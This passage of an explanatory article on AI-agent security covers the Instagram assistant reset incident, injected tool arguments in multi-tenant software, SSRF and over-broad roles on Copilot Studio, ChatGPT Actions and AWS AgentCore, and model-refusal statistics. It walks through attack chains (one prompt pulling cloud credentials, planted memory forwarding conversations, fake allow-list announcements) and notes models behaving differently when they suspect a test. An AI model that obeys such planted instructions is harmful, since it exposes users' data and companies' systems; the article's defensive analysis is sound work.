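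Meta told Maine that 20,225 people were affected. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), a New York Times report, drew on internal documents that put the total at about 34,000 accounts. Of these, attackers breached 20,000 and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. Meta's figure may still be somewhat high. Its letter calls its count of 37 people in Nebraska an upper bound, because some of the logins may have come from the accounts' real owners.

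Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, stopped the attack. The attacker could reset the password but not log in. Meta's Nebraska count leaves out accounts with this protection, which may explain part of the gap between 20,000 and 34,000.

Meta's letter says that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path". Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told The New York Times that some back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause. Meta is right that the check belonged in back-end code, which can compare two email addresses exactly and can't be persuaded to ignore a mismatch. But this is only a partial defence, because Meta chose to let anyone on the internet start a reset through the assistant, and the safety of that reset depended on the comparison. A test with an unregistered address would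 have revealed the bug.

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots, like human support staff, are open to persuasion and trickery. That is generally true, but the Instagram attackers needed little trickery. The request in the video was direct and polite, whereas a person who deceives a support worker usually needs a convincing story. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about LLMs, thought the incident hardly qualified as prompt injection. He objected to connecting a support bot to a process that could hand over an account in one exchange.

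Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the outstanding reset links and promised to fix the address check before relaunching. According to the documents that Isaac and Tan describe, it paused one related experiment and left its other AI products running. It had a reason to keep them, because it credits its automated support with a 30% rise in the number of US and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts in the previous year.

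### A check that passes for the wrong hotel

A programmer could have fixed the shop, the medical assistant and Instagram by adding or repairing one comparison in each. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) examine a problem that remains when the comparison is present and correct. They studied their own organisation's hotel-management software, in which many hotels share one database. Each hotel is a *tenant*, one of several customers whose data the service holds.

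Suppose the agent has a tool for reading reservations, and the tool takes a hotel number. Before answering, the server looks up the user's *entitlement*, the full set of hotels whose data that user may reach. Baig and colleagues call this arrangement *parameter-mediated authorization*. If *p* is the user, *t* the hotel named in the request and *E*(*p*) the user's entitlement, the rule is:

return Rows(*t*) if *t* ∈ *E*(*p*), and otherwise refuse.

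This works well for a receptionist who is entitled to access only one hotel. But a regional manager might be responsible for 40, and the check will approve any of the 40 hotel numbers because the rule doesn't specify which hotel the manager is working on.

Developers have been able to ignore this because of a premise they rarely state. As Baig and colleagues put it, the caller's program text determines *t* for a given user, and an attacker who controls neither that text nor the user's credential cannot influence *t*. An ordinary web page satisfies this premise. When the manager opens the page for hotel 7, its code puts a 7 in every request. A supplier can email the manager about hotel 12, but the email doesn't affect the page's code, so the server can safely assume that the manager chose the number in the request.

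With an agent, the model generates the hotel number from everything in its context. Suppose the manager asks it to read the supplier's email and then list hotel 7's arrivals. If the email contains an instruction to look up hotel 12, the model may supply 12. The server confirms that the manager has access to hotel 12 and returns its reservations. The supplier has not changed any code or stolen a credential, the only two routes the premise covered.

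Even extensive testing can't guarantee that a model will always choose the right arguments. The same input can produce different arguments on different runs, so a thousand correct trials show only that the error rate is probably low. The entitlement check won't catch the remaining errors either. In a 373-trial experiment by Baig and colleagues, agents given an ordinary-sounding pretext made 26 requests for another of the user's hotels, and a correct entitlement check approved all of them.

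### How much one injection can reach

Once an attacker can influence *t*, the entitlement check protects only what lies outside the entitlement. Baig and colleagues express what remains in reach as a union:

Reachable(*p*) = ⋃ Rows(*t*), over every *t* in *E*(*p*).

For the manager, this means every row for all 40 hotels. If each hotel has 5,000 reservations, the union contains 40 × 5,000 = 200,000 rows, but the manager's task needs at most 5,000. The other 195,000 (97.5%) are unrelated to the task. The server would still refuse a request for a forty-first hotel. For the receptionist, the union is the 5,000 rows the job requires, so an attacker gains nothing from a wrong hotel number.

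A single wrong argument can expose much more data when it points to a larger hotel. In the database that Baig and colleagues studied, the amount of data per tenant spans several orders of magnitude. If the manager is working on a guesthouse with 200 reservations and the model supplies the hotel number of a resort with 50,000, one approved call could expose 250 times as much data as the task needed.

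Most users of the system can access only a small number of records, so the exposure is concentrated among the few who manage many hotels. It can also grow without any change to the agent. If an administrator gives a manager of 40 hotels another ten, each successful injection can reach the records of all 50.

The union is what the check permits, but a real attack would probably expose less data. Each call names one hotel, and tools often limit the number of rows they return, so copying everything would take at least 40 calls and possibly far more. Some tools also leave out sensitive columns. To estimate its likely losses, a company would need to know these limits and how often its model follows planted instructions.

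The formula can be too optimistic because it assumes that the server filters every table it reads. Database queries often combine several tables. For example, a tool might take reservations from one table and look up each guest's details in another. If the software applies the hotel filter only to reservations, the guest table remains unfiltered.

In the system that Baig and colleagues studied, hotels shared guest records, so a returning guest's booking at one hotel could point to a record that another hotel had created. In the worst case they found, 15.72% of rows pointed to another tenant's record, and every such record they inspected contained a name and a telephone number. A carelessly written tool could therefore show a manager guest details from a hotel they had no right to see, even if the model supplied the right hotel number. The researchers measured the links between the tables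 but did not run such a query on the live data.

### When a plain request is enough

An attacker who is also the user needs no injection if the software doesn't check the user and the model has no reason to refuse. This was the case on Instagram and in the shop's order chatbot. A rule in the model's instructions makes the attack harder, as it did in Quarkslab's second test, because the attacker then has to get the model to ignore the rule. But the tool will still return any record the model requests.

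If the user is honest, the attacker has to plant instructions in something the agent will read. The supplier has no login to the hotel system and can't chat with the manager's agent, so they have to put the injection in the email. They also need a way to get the data out, as the attacker did in the hotel review example. Quarkslab's testers didn't need one, because they supplied the page with the hidden comment while logged in as John Doe, and the assistant displayed patient 2's history to them. If a stranger had written the page, only John Doe would have seen the history.

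The pretext in Baig and colleagues' experiment falls between these cases. The user's message asked the agent to fetch the same figures for a second hotel, for comparison. The researchers counted the result as a leak because the task concerned one hotel. Their criterion is stricter than the confused-deputy test, since a manager with access to both hotels uses only their own authority to compare them. The same sentence in a supplier's email would be an attack. A filter that looks only at the wording can't tell the two apart, because the difference is who wrote it.

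A model can also choose the wrong hotel without an attacker, perhaps because two hotels have similar names. Whatever the cause, the mistake may be hard to find afterwards. The audit log in the system that Baig and colleagues studied records which tables a query touched but not which hotel it selected, so if the model reads hotel 12 when the manager wanted hotel 7, the log entry looks the same as one for a correct request.

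## What was found on Microsoft's, OpenAI's and Amazon's agent platforms

Many companies run their agents on platforms rented from Microsoft, OpenAI or Amazon, which supply the servers, the runtime and sometimes the permissions. Such a company can check every record lookup in its own code, as Quarkslab did in the medical assistant, and still inherit a weakness from the platform. Researchers have found web-request features that could reach a platform's internal machines, and set-up tools that gave each new agent far more authority than it needed.

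### Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's service for building chatbots that work with a company's own data. The builder can define a topic, which makes the chatbot take a set action when a user says a certain phrase. One possible action is a web request, and the builder chooses its address and headers. *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* describes how Tenable's researchers used these requests to get into Microsoft's own infrastructure.

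They began by pointing the action at the metadata service of the machine that ran their chatbot. Microsoft had prepared for this. The request failed, and so did two common ways of disguising the address. But the filter checked only the first destination. When the researchers sent the request to a server of their own, which redirected it to the metadata service, it got through. (MLflow's defence later failed in the same way.)

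As a second defence, the metadata service in Microsoft's Azure cloud rejects any request that lacks a particular header, or that carries a header showing that another machine forwarded it. This stops many SSRF attacks, because the attacker often controls only the request's address. Copilot Studio also let the builder write headers, and a flaw in how it processed them let Tenable's request meet both conditions.

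The metadata service then returned an access token for the machine's managed identity, Azure's equivalent of an execution role. The researchers used the token to find an internal Cosmos DB database and saw that they could get its master keys, which grant read and write access. The database accepted connections only from Microsoft's own network, so the keys would not have worked from Tenable's computers. But the chatbot was on that network, so the researchers sent their request through it, and the database answered.

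Tenable repeated the test from several customer accounts and confirmed that the accounts shared this infrastructure. It found no other customer's data immediately accessible, and it doesn't know how much damage an attacker could have done with write access. Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2024-38206, as critical. According to The Hacker News' *Copilot Studio Vulnerability* (2024), Microsoft said in an advisory of 6 August 2024 that it had dealt with the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything.

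The phrase triggered a request that the builder had written in advance. The attack did not involve persuading a model, so better resistance to prompt injection would have made no difference.

### ChatGPT's Actions

In November 2025 Jacob Krut, a researcher at Open Security, reported a similar flaw in ChatGPT. Users can build custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT for particular purposes. The Actions feature lets a custom GPT call an outside service at an address its builder supplies. Krut used a redirect to send OpenAI's server to its own metadata service, also on Azure, and supplied the required header through the Actions settings. This gave him a token for Azure's management interface. OpenAI rated the flaw high severity and patched it.

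Here too, the attacker was the person who built the chatbot. At Microsoft and OpenAI, the credentials belonged to the platform, and nobody disputed that the companies were responsible for the fix, because only they could change the software or the permissions. At Amazon, the credentials belonged to the customer, but Amazon's software had set their permissions.

### How AgentCore works

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which AWS released in late 2025, runs agents for customers who don't want to manage servers. A customer supplies the agent's code, and AgentCore starts a machine whenever somebody uses the agent.

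AgentCore Runtime runs each user session in its own *microVM*, a small virtual machine with separate memory and files. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* says that code in one microVM cannot reach another customer's workloads, and that AgentCore destroys the machine when the session ends. If two people are chatting with the same support agent, code in a malicious file that one of them uploads can't read the other's files.

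The agent also needs permission to use other Amazon services, and it gets this from an execution role. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* lists four kinds of component that can have one:

- Runtime runs the customer's own agent.
- Harness adds a ready-made agent loop on top of Runtime.
- Code Interpreter runs code, often written by a model.
- Custom Browser lets an agent operate a web browser.

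Runtime and Harness must have a role, but a customer can create the other two without one. Without a role, their microVMs hold no cloud credentials for an attacker to steal.

Finally, each microVM has its own metadata service, which supplies the role's credentials at the same address as on Amazon's ordinary rented servers. AWS notes that this works whichever network mode the customer chooses, so cutting a component off from the internet does not remove the credentials from its machine. (BeyondTrust also found a way to get data out of the code interpreter's isolated mode, according to Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026).)

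The microVM's isolation does not limit the role, because the role's permissions apply in Amazon's central services, outside the microVM. Suppose the role on a support agent's microVM allows it to read a payroll agent's stored conversations. Code in the support agent's microVM can get those conversations from Amazon on request, so an attacker running code there does not need to break out.

### The starter toolkit's default role

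Amazon offers a starter toolkit that deploys an agent with a single command. It creates the runtime, a store for the agent's memory, a repository for its *container image* (a package of the agent's code and files) and an execution role. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the role's permissions covered resources across the customer's whole account. The permissions used wildcards, asterisks that match every resource of a given type, where they could have named the new agent's own resources.

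AgentCore agents keep recent conversations and longer-term notes in memory stores, and one of the role's permissions let it read or alter the store of any agent in the account. An attacker with the role's credentials could read what users had told other agents, or plant a note that another agent would later read as part of its own history. Besides the credentials, the attacker needed only the store's ID, which was hard to guess.

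The role also had permission to download any container image in the account, including images for software unrelated to agents. Images contain source code and settings, and Unit 42 found a target agent's memory ID in a file inside that agent's image. The attacker could therefore get the ID from the image and use it to open the agent's memory.

The role could also run code in any code interpreter in the account. An interpreter acts with its own execution role, whichever agent calls it. If a finance agent's interpreter could read a company's financial records, a support agent could read them by sending code to that interpreter, which would then also be a confused deputy. An attacker who already had the support agent's credentials could do this without prompt injection.

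The fourth permission let the role invoke any other agent. An attacker might therefore be able to get the information by asking a more privileged agent, without needing the image or the memory ID.

Unit 42 called this combination "Agent God Mode". The name somewhat overstates the access, since the wildcards it documented covered AgentCore resources and container images, not every service in the account. But an attacker could also use other agents' interpreters to reach whatever the interpreters' roles allowed. *AgentCore or AgentSore*, from the security company Mitigant, reproduced the attack paths and points out that the theft is hard to detect because downloading an image and reading an ID from it look like legitimate activity.

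An AgentCore agent needs access to its own memory and image, but the toolkit gave it access to every agent's. Tymshare made a similar choice when it gave its compiler permission to write to a whole directory because it needed to write one file there.

### AgentCorruption

Unit 42's report on the role starts from an agent that an attacker has already compromised. On 8 October 2026, Zenity Labs, the research group of an agent-security company, published AgentCorruption, a complete attack that began with one prompt to one public agent.

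The agent was the kind a company might put on its website for customer support, and it had an ordinary tool for making web requests. The tool came from Strands, an open-source framework for building agents, according to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), a summary of a report by The Decoder. The researchers' prompt led the agent to open the metadata service's address and return the role's temporary credentials. The researchers then used those credentials outside the agent for the rest of the attack.

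The researchers could now list the other agents in the same account and region, including internal ones the public could not contact. Spcnet.it reports that they could invoke those agents, read their active sessions and download their code. They also got into Secrets Manager, Amazon's store for passwords and keys, and other agents' settings, where they found credentials for outside services. Zenity Labs' *Security Research* adds that an attacker could delete private conversations or hijack them by changing the chat history.

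Changing the stored conversation history works because the model receives it as text and has no independent record to compare it with. If an attacker adds a message in which the user approves a payment, the model treats it as the user's own.

An attacker could use the same weakness to keep access after the credentials expired. Zenity's researchers wrote instructions into one agent's long-term memory that made it forward later conversations to an address they controlled. The forwarding continued without further use of the stolen credentials, so a company that revoked them and repaired the web tool would still have had to find and delete the planted memory.

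The attack reached one customer's agents in one region, and there is no evidence that it reached other customers. Headlines about "every agent in a region" can therefore mislead. Zenity's title, *How A Single Prompt Collapsed The Entire Cloud Security Model*, overstates the result, because the separation between customers held. However, if a company runs its support, payroll and legal agents in one account and region, the attack could reach all of them. According to Spcnet.it, nobody has observed criminals using the attack.

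Unlike the Copilot Studio attack, this one depended on a model producing the call to the metadata service. If the model had refused, the researchers would have needed another way to get the credentials.

### Separating the two flaws

AgentCorruption combined a flaw in how the metadata service answered requests with a role that had too many permissions. Either problem alone would have done much less harm. Amazon fixed the two problems at different times.

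The metadata service was vulnerable because it answered plain web requests. The newer version of the protocol requires the caller to get a session token through a different type of request, then include it in a header when asking for credentials. A tool that can only open web addresses can't do either step. In its companion report on AgentCore's network isolation, Unit 42 called the lack of a token requirement a "critical security regression", because Amazon's ordinary rented servers usually require a token by default.

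With a properly limited role, this flaw would have exposed little beyond the public agent, and the payroll agent would have been safe. The exposure could still be serious, because one agent's memory may hold conversations with thousands of people and the agent uses the same role for all of them. An attacker could read other customers' support chats even if the role allowed access only to that agent's memory store.

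The role greatly increased what an attacker could do after getting in, although it did not itself provide a way in. It would have been just as dangerous if an attacker had obtained the credentials by running code inside the microVM, because code can complete both steps of the newer protocol. Unit 42 therefore considered the missing token much less important for Code Interpreter, which runs code by design. In September 2026 BeyondTrust described how a crafted package name could run commands in Code Interpreter and reveal its credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*.

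Unit 42 and Zenity reported overlapping problems about five weeks apart, and the fixes took most of a year:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Unit 42 reports the metadata flaw and the default role to Amazon |
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports AgentCorruption |
| 14 February 2026 | Amazon makes newly deployed agents use only the newer metadata protocol |
| 30 June 2026 | AgentCore starts refusing to run agents that don't require the newer protocol |
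| September 2026 | Amazon narrows the default role |
| 8 October 2026 | Zenity publishes its findings |

By February, new AgentCore agents used only the newer protocol, though SC Media says this of AgentCore as a whole. Owners of older agents could switch off the old protocol themselves from February, but some may not have known that they should. AWS closed this gap in June by rejecting calls to any agent that had not switched. The browser and code interpreter tools still accepted both versions of the protocol by default when Unit 42 published its report.

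The role took longer to fix than the metadata service. The September change came more than nine months after Unit 42's first report, and for more than six of those months a new agent could have the repaired metadata service but still have the old role.

Spcnet.it reports that the new default role can no longer invoke other agents, read their private conversations or freely access Secrets Manager. The report does not mention container images, so it is unclear whether the role can still download other agents' code. Companies also have reason to check their older agents, because a change to the default would not normally rewrite a role that already exists in a customer's account. AWS's *Security and access controls* says the customer owns the execution role for Harness.

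### Who should have narrowed the role

Amazon told Unit 42 that roles created by the toolkit's automatic set-up had a "flat permission structure" and "should never be used in a production system". In its security guidance, Amazon also tells customers to write policies that allow only the actions and resources an agent needs.

This follows from what cloud companies call *shared responsibility*, in which the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what runs on it. For AgentCore, Amazon is responsible for the operating system's core, the network infrastructure and the isolation between microVMs. Customers are responsible for permissions, the agent's code, and "input validation and prompt injection prevention". They must also keep track of which user each session belongs to, because AgentCore doesn't enforce this. If a customer's software accepts any session ID a browser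 sends, it may have the same flaw as the chatbots that let people open strangers' conversations by changing a number.

This division is defensible, since Amazon can't know whether a customer's agent should read the sales database or only the product catalogue. If the set-up tool granted almost no permissions, agents would fail on their first useful task, and a developer in a hurry might respond by granting every permission. Unit 42 itself credits the toolkit with making deployment much easier.

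Unit 42 objects that the default favours ease of deployment over limited permissions. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'* puts it more bluntly: "The convenience is the problem." A developer tries the toolkit, the agent works, and the company deploys it without revisiting the permissions.

Unit 42 has the better argument about the permissions it criticised. The toolkit had created the agent's memory store and image repository, so it could have written their names into the role without any information about the customer's business. Amazon's September change also shows that a narrower default was possible. Amazon added the warning to the toolkit's documentation only after Unit 42 reported the problem, so the earliest customers could not have read it there.

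Amazon's argument is stronger for permissions outside AgentCore, because no default can determine which customer records a particular agent needs. Someone at the company deploying the agent has to decide. The researchers' wider claim, that defaults determine what companies deploy, is plausible, but Unit 42 gives no figure for how many production agents used the generated role. Amazon's warning worked if almost every company replaced the role before launch, but it was inadequate if most kept it, however clearly it was worded.

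Customers could not fix the metadata flaw themselves because they could not patch AgentCore's machines. Until Amazon provided the newer protocol, they could only limit what an agent's tools requested and reduce the possible damage by restricting what its role allowed.

Amazon's guidance has a section on preventing confused deputies, but the deputy there is Amazon's service, not the customer's agent. Amazon tells customers to restrict which AgentCore resources can assume a role, so that nobody can trick the service into using the role for the wrong resource. This restriction doesn't stop a prompt-injected agent, because the agent is allowed to use its role. Amazon's advice to give the role no more privilege than the people who can invoke the agent is more relevant. Anyone on the internet can invoke a public support agent, so by that standard the toolkit's role was far too powerful for such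 an agent.

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, later made a similar point, writing on 23 November that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and that many jobs would call for less, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). Amazon has also announced separate identities for individual agents, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that customers should still want independent assurance when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the runtime and the security controls. AgentCorruption supports her point, since outside researchers found both flaws in a service that Amazon had designed and secured itself.

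Google's agent software has had a related problem, though it did not involve a default role. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) reports that forged data could make tools run without the model's involvement in both AgentCore and Google's Agent Development Kit. Amazon applied its fix to AgentCore automatically. Google released its fix in version 2.5.0 of the kit, which protects only agents whose developers install it. What an attacker could gain again depended on what each agent's tools could do.

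## The case for relying on the model to refuse

AgentCorruption would have failed at its first step if the support agent's model had refused to open the metadata service's address. Engineers who favour this defence want the model to recognise such requests and refuse them.

The best argument for relying on the model to refuse is that it can use the context of an instruction, while a permission check evaluates only the resulting call. In the hotel example, a model can detect that the manager asked about hotel 7 and that hotel 12 came up only in a supplier's email. In Kale's PDF case, too, the only sign of an attack was the document's content.

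Relying on the model to refuse also avoids the need for a separate policy for each tool. A company that connects its agent to dozens of tools would otherwise have to write rules for each one's arguments, much as Tymshare would have had to keep adding file names to its compiler. A model trained not to follow instructions in web pages can refuse them even when they involve a newly added tool whose author forgot to check addresses.

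Operators also benefit when a laboratory improves its model, often without changing their own software. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* reports that simple injections that had worked on older models, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, no longer worked reliably on newer ones.

### Training against injection

*GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trains its models to resist injection by having another model, GPT-Red, attack them. For each simulated task, OpenAI specifies what the attacker controls, such as an email body or a tool's output, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red writes an injection, observes the result and tries again, earning a reward when the attack works. The defending models earn a reward only when they resist and still finish the user's task, so they can't get a perfect score by refusing everything.

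OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. One class of direct injection succeeded at least 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in the new family. Overall, Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. In its tests, OpenAI found that the training had not made the model less capable or more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

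OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, did better still on indirect injection, which matters more for an agent that reads strangers' web pages. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the September release, reports 99.79% resistance to indirect injection, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% resistance to direct injection. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests because recent models had nearly stopped failing them. But not every new model is as resistant. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra, resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, which means it failed nearly 14 times as often as Astra.

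The rate also depends heavily on who writes the attacks and how many attempts the attacker gets. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, used 1,810 attacks from its red-teaming contests. When an attacker had 15 attempts per scenario, Astra's estimated failure rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's results vary just as widely. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reported from the model's system card. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on the later Claude Fable 5 succeeded 0.41% of the time in coding tasks. Anthropic reported in the Fable 5 system card that Mythos 5, which performs like Fable 5 in these tests, had the best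 result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect injections | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injections | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
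| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |

The rows describe different tests, so readers can't use them to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's. They do show progress between models given the same test. A company should look for a result on the kind of work its own agent does, since Opus 4.6's perfect score in coding didn't predict its performance on a graphical interface.

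Also, if a model refuses a request because it suspects a test, it might not refuse the same request from a customer. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the November releases of Fable and Mythos said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that OpenAI also saw more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, along with some loss of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give forbidden help).

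### Rules in the prompt and filters on the input

Companies that deploy agents usually can't retrain the model, but they can write rules into its instructions. OpenAI tested a rule that told the model when to stop and ask for the user's approval, using simulated workplace software with ambiguous tasks and complicated permissions. The rule cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and data leaks, from 18.8% to 8.0%. For Astra the rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and leaks became very slightly more common. Presumably Astra's training had already taught it most of what the rule said. The difficulty in this test came largely from confusing tasks, so it is weaker evidence about how well a rule works against somebody trying to defeat it.

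A company can also put an *input classifier* in front of the model. This separate software, often a smaller model, scans incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an injection. It can be updated without changing the agent, and it helps with crude attacks. But it classifies text by its wording, which can be the same in an honest request and an attack, as in the hotel example.

Strict filters can also stop the agent from doing its job. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) describes a November study of small models in which an agent with an input filter finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks during one type of attack. An attacker who can't steal data from such an agent may still keep it from doing most of its work by planting text that sets off the filter.

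The TicketOracle researchers looked for ready-made filters in Guardrails AI, a framework for checking a model's inputs and outputs. Most did not fit the attacks they were studying. The exception, a check on database queries, would not help against a request to an internal address.

### The TicketOracle experiment

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, published in August 2026, tests whether the model refuses in a situation almost identical to that of the planted hotel review. The researchers built TicketOracle, a concert website with an assistant that answers questions about events, prices and reviews. The assistant's one tool sends a GET request to any address the model supplies and returns the response, cut to a fixed length. The same machine runs an administration interface that holds users' personal details and can delete accounts. The interface accepts connections only from programs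 on that machine, so the assistant can reach it but an outsider can't.

The researchers deliberately left out any address check in the tool's code. The attacker has no login and can only chat with the assistant and post text about an event. The attacker must also guess the administration addresses, which is realistic because developers tend to use conventional names. In every scenario the attacker supplies the full address, so the model only has to pass it on.

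There were five scenarios. In the first four, the attacker types the request into the chat:

- **Port probing:** the assistant contacts a numbered port on its own machine, and the attacker infers from the reply whether a service is running there.
- **Data leak:** the assistant opens an administration page and repeats users' details.
- **State change:** the assistant opens an address that deletes a user or an event, and reports the confirmation.
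- **Blind request:** the assistant triggers a similar change, but the page returns nothing.
- **Planted review:** the attacker hides the request in a review, and an innocent user later asks what people think of the event.

The researchers ran each scenario ten times on each of seven models in April 2026. For most scenarios, they counted an attack as successful only if the assistant made the request and repeated the data it returned. For blind requests, they checked the server's log instead. They then added an allow-list of addresses and event identifiers to the assistant's instructions and told the model to refuse anything else. The table shows successes out of ten, with results for the planted review before and after that change.

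| Model | Port probing | Data leak | State change | Blind request | Planted review | Planted review, with allow-list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
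| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never complied, while Llama 3.3 complied every time an attacker asked directly. All seven models ran in the same application, so whether these attacks worked depended on the model. Models also behaved differently in Baig and colleagues' hotel experiment. These results are good evidence that refusal matters. The laboratories have since replaced both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 with newer models.

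The models in the middle of the table are harder to rely on. Gemini carried out the state change in all ten trials but never the blind request, although the damage to the database would have been the same. GPT-oss never gave the user records to an attacker who asked for them in the chat, yet it followed a planted review half the time. Qwen and DeepSeek obeyed most direct requests but ignored the review. A company that had tested only one of these attacks could have badly misjudged its model.

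#### An allow-list made of words

With the allow-list in place, all seven models refused all the direct attacks. The list was only text in the prompt, and no code compared it with the address in the tool call. If it had, Llama could not have reached the administration page in ten out of ten trials. The paper is therefore wrong to attribute the refusals to the list catching forbidden addresses before the model's reasoning can act on them.

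The planted review shows the weakness of an allow-list that the model has to enforce. To attack the version with the allow-list, the researchers added a false announcement to the review that the list now included the internal address. Successful attacks on GPT-oss fell from five to none, even though the attack was stronger, while those on Llama rose from six to ten. The rule may not have caused Llama's increase, because the attack changed at the same time as the defence and the extra wording may account for all of it. The result does show that an attacker can respond to a written rule by adding text that claims the rule has changed. The false announcement would not have changed a list in the fetch tool's code.

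### Cheaper models and better-worded attacks

A much larger comparison suggests that the TicketOracle pattern is general. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests of 27 models. The 12 cheaper models, the kind a company might choose for high-volume work, had a mean attempt rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for the 15 flagship models.

An attempt here means the model issued an unauthorised tool call or produced a specific marker that the test used as evidence. Because everything ran in a sandbox and no real data left it, the rates describe what the model tried to do, and a real system with other defences would suffer fewer breaches. The two means also have no confidence intervals, and each group has outliers. But the difference is large, and it matters commercially because companies often most want to save money on the support assistants that strangers can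 talk to.

The attacks in the sweep were *task-aligned*, meaning they presented the forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task. For some models, the researchers also tried a cruder attack that requested the same action without that justification. Gemma-3-12b-it, a small model from Google, never attempted the action under the crude attack but attempted it at a rate of 0.571 under the task-aligned one. Mistral-large's rate rose from 0.027 to 0.459. The task-aligned attack was not always more effective, however. Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, was more vulnerable to it in English but less vulnerable in Spanish, where its rate fell from 0.240 to 0.040. Mellafe Zuvic warns that problems with the model's output format might explain part of that result.

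Gemma's result is a reason to be cautious about the zeros in the TicketOracle table. The TicketOracle researchers did not try to optimise their attacks against each model, because they wanted to study requests to internal addresses, not invent new ways of persuading models. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 resisted the wording they received, but another wording might have worked.

### What ten refusals can prove

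Even for one fixed attack, ten refusals leave a lot of room for failure. Suppose the model's true failure rate is *p* and each trial is independent. The chance of ten refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 1 − 0.741 = 0.259.

Zero failures in ten trials shows, at 95% confidence, only that the model complies at most about 26% of the time. The true rate for Opus 4.6 is probably far lower, but the experiment can't show that. To establish a rate below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

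The TicketOracle trials were not independent either, because the ten trials in each scenario shared one conversation. By the second trial, the model could read its first refusal. Opus 4.6's refusals shrank from long explanations to almost single words over the conversation, which suggests that earlier answers were shaping later ones. The same effect may have helped Llama to keep complying. If each conversation counts as one trial, Opus 4.6 had no failures in five trials without the allow-list, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%, by the same calculation with 5 trials instead of 10.

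OpenAI's automated tests involve far more attacks, so sampling error is a smaller worry there, but even a low failure rate lets many attacks through at high volume. Suppose an assistant handles a million requests a day and one in a thousand makes it read planted instructions. At GPT-6 Astra's failure rate of 0.21% on indirect injections, about two of those 1,000 daily attacks would succeed, or about 770 a year. At GPT-6 Sol's rate, about 29 a day would succeed. Most real attackers are less skilled than GPT-Red, so the true numbers would probably be lower for the same volume of attacks, but an attacker who found wording that worked could post it in many places.

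The harm from two successful attacks a day would depend on what the agent can reach. They might expose two strangers' shipping addresses, but Zenity needed only one successful attack to take over every agent in a customer's account and region.

### Attackers who adapt

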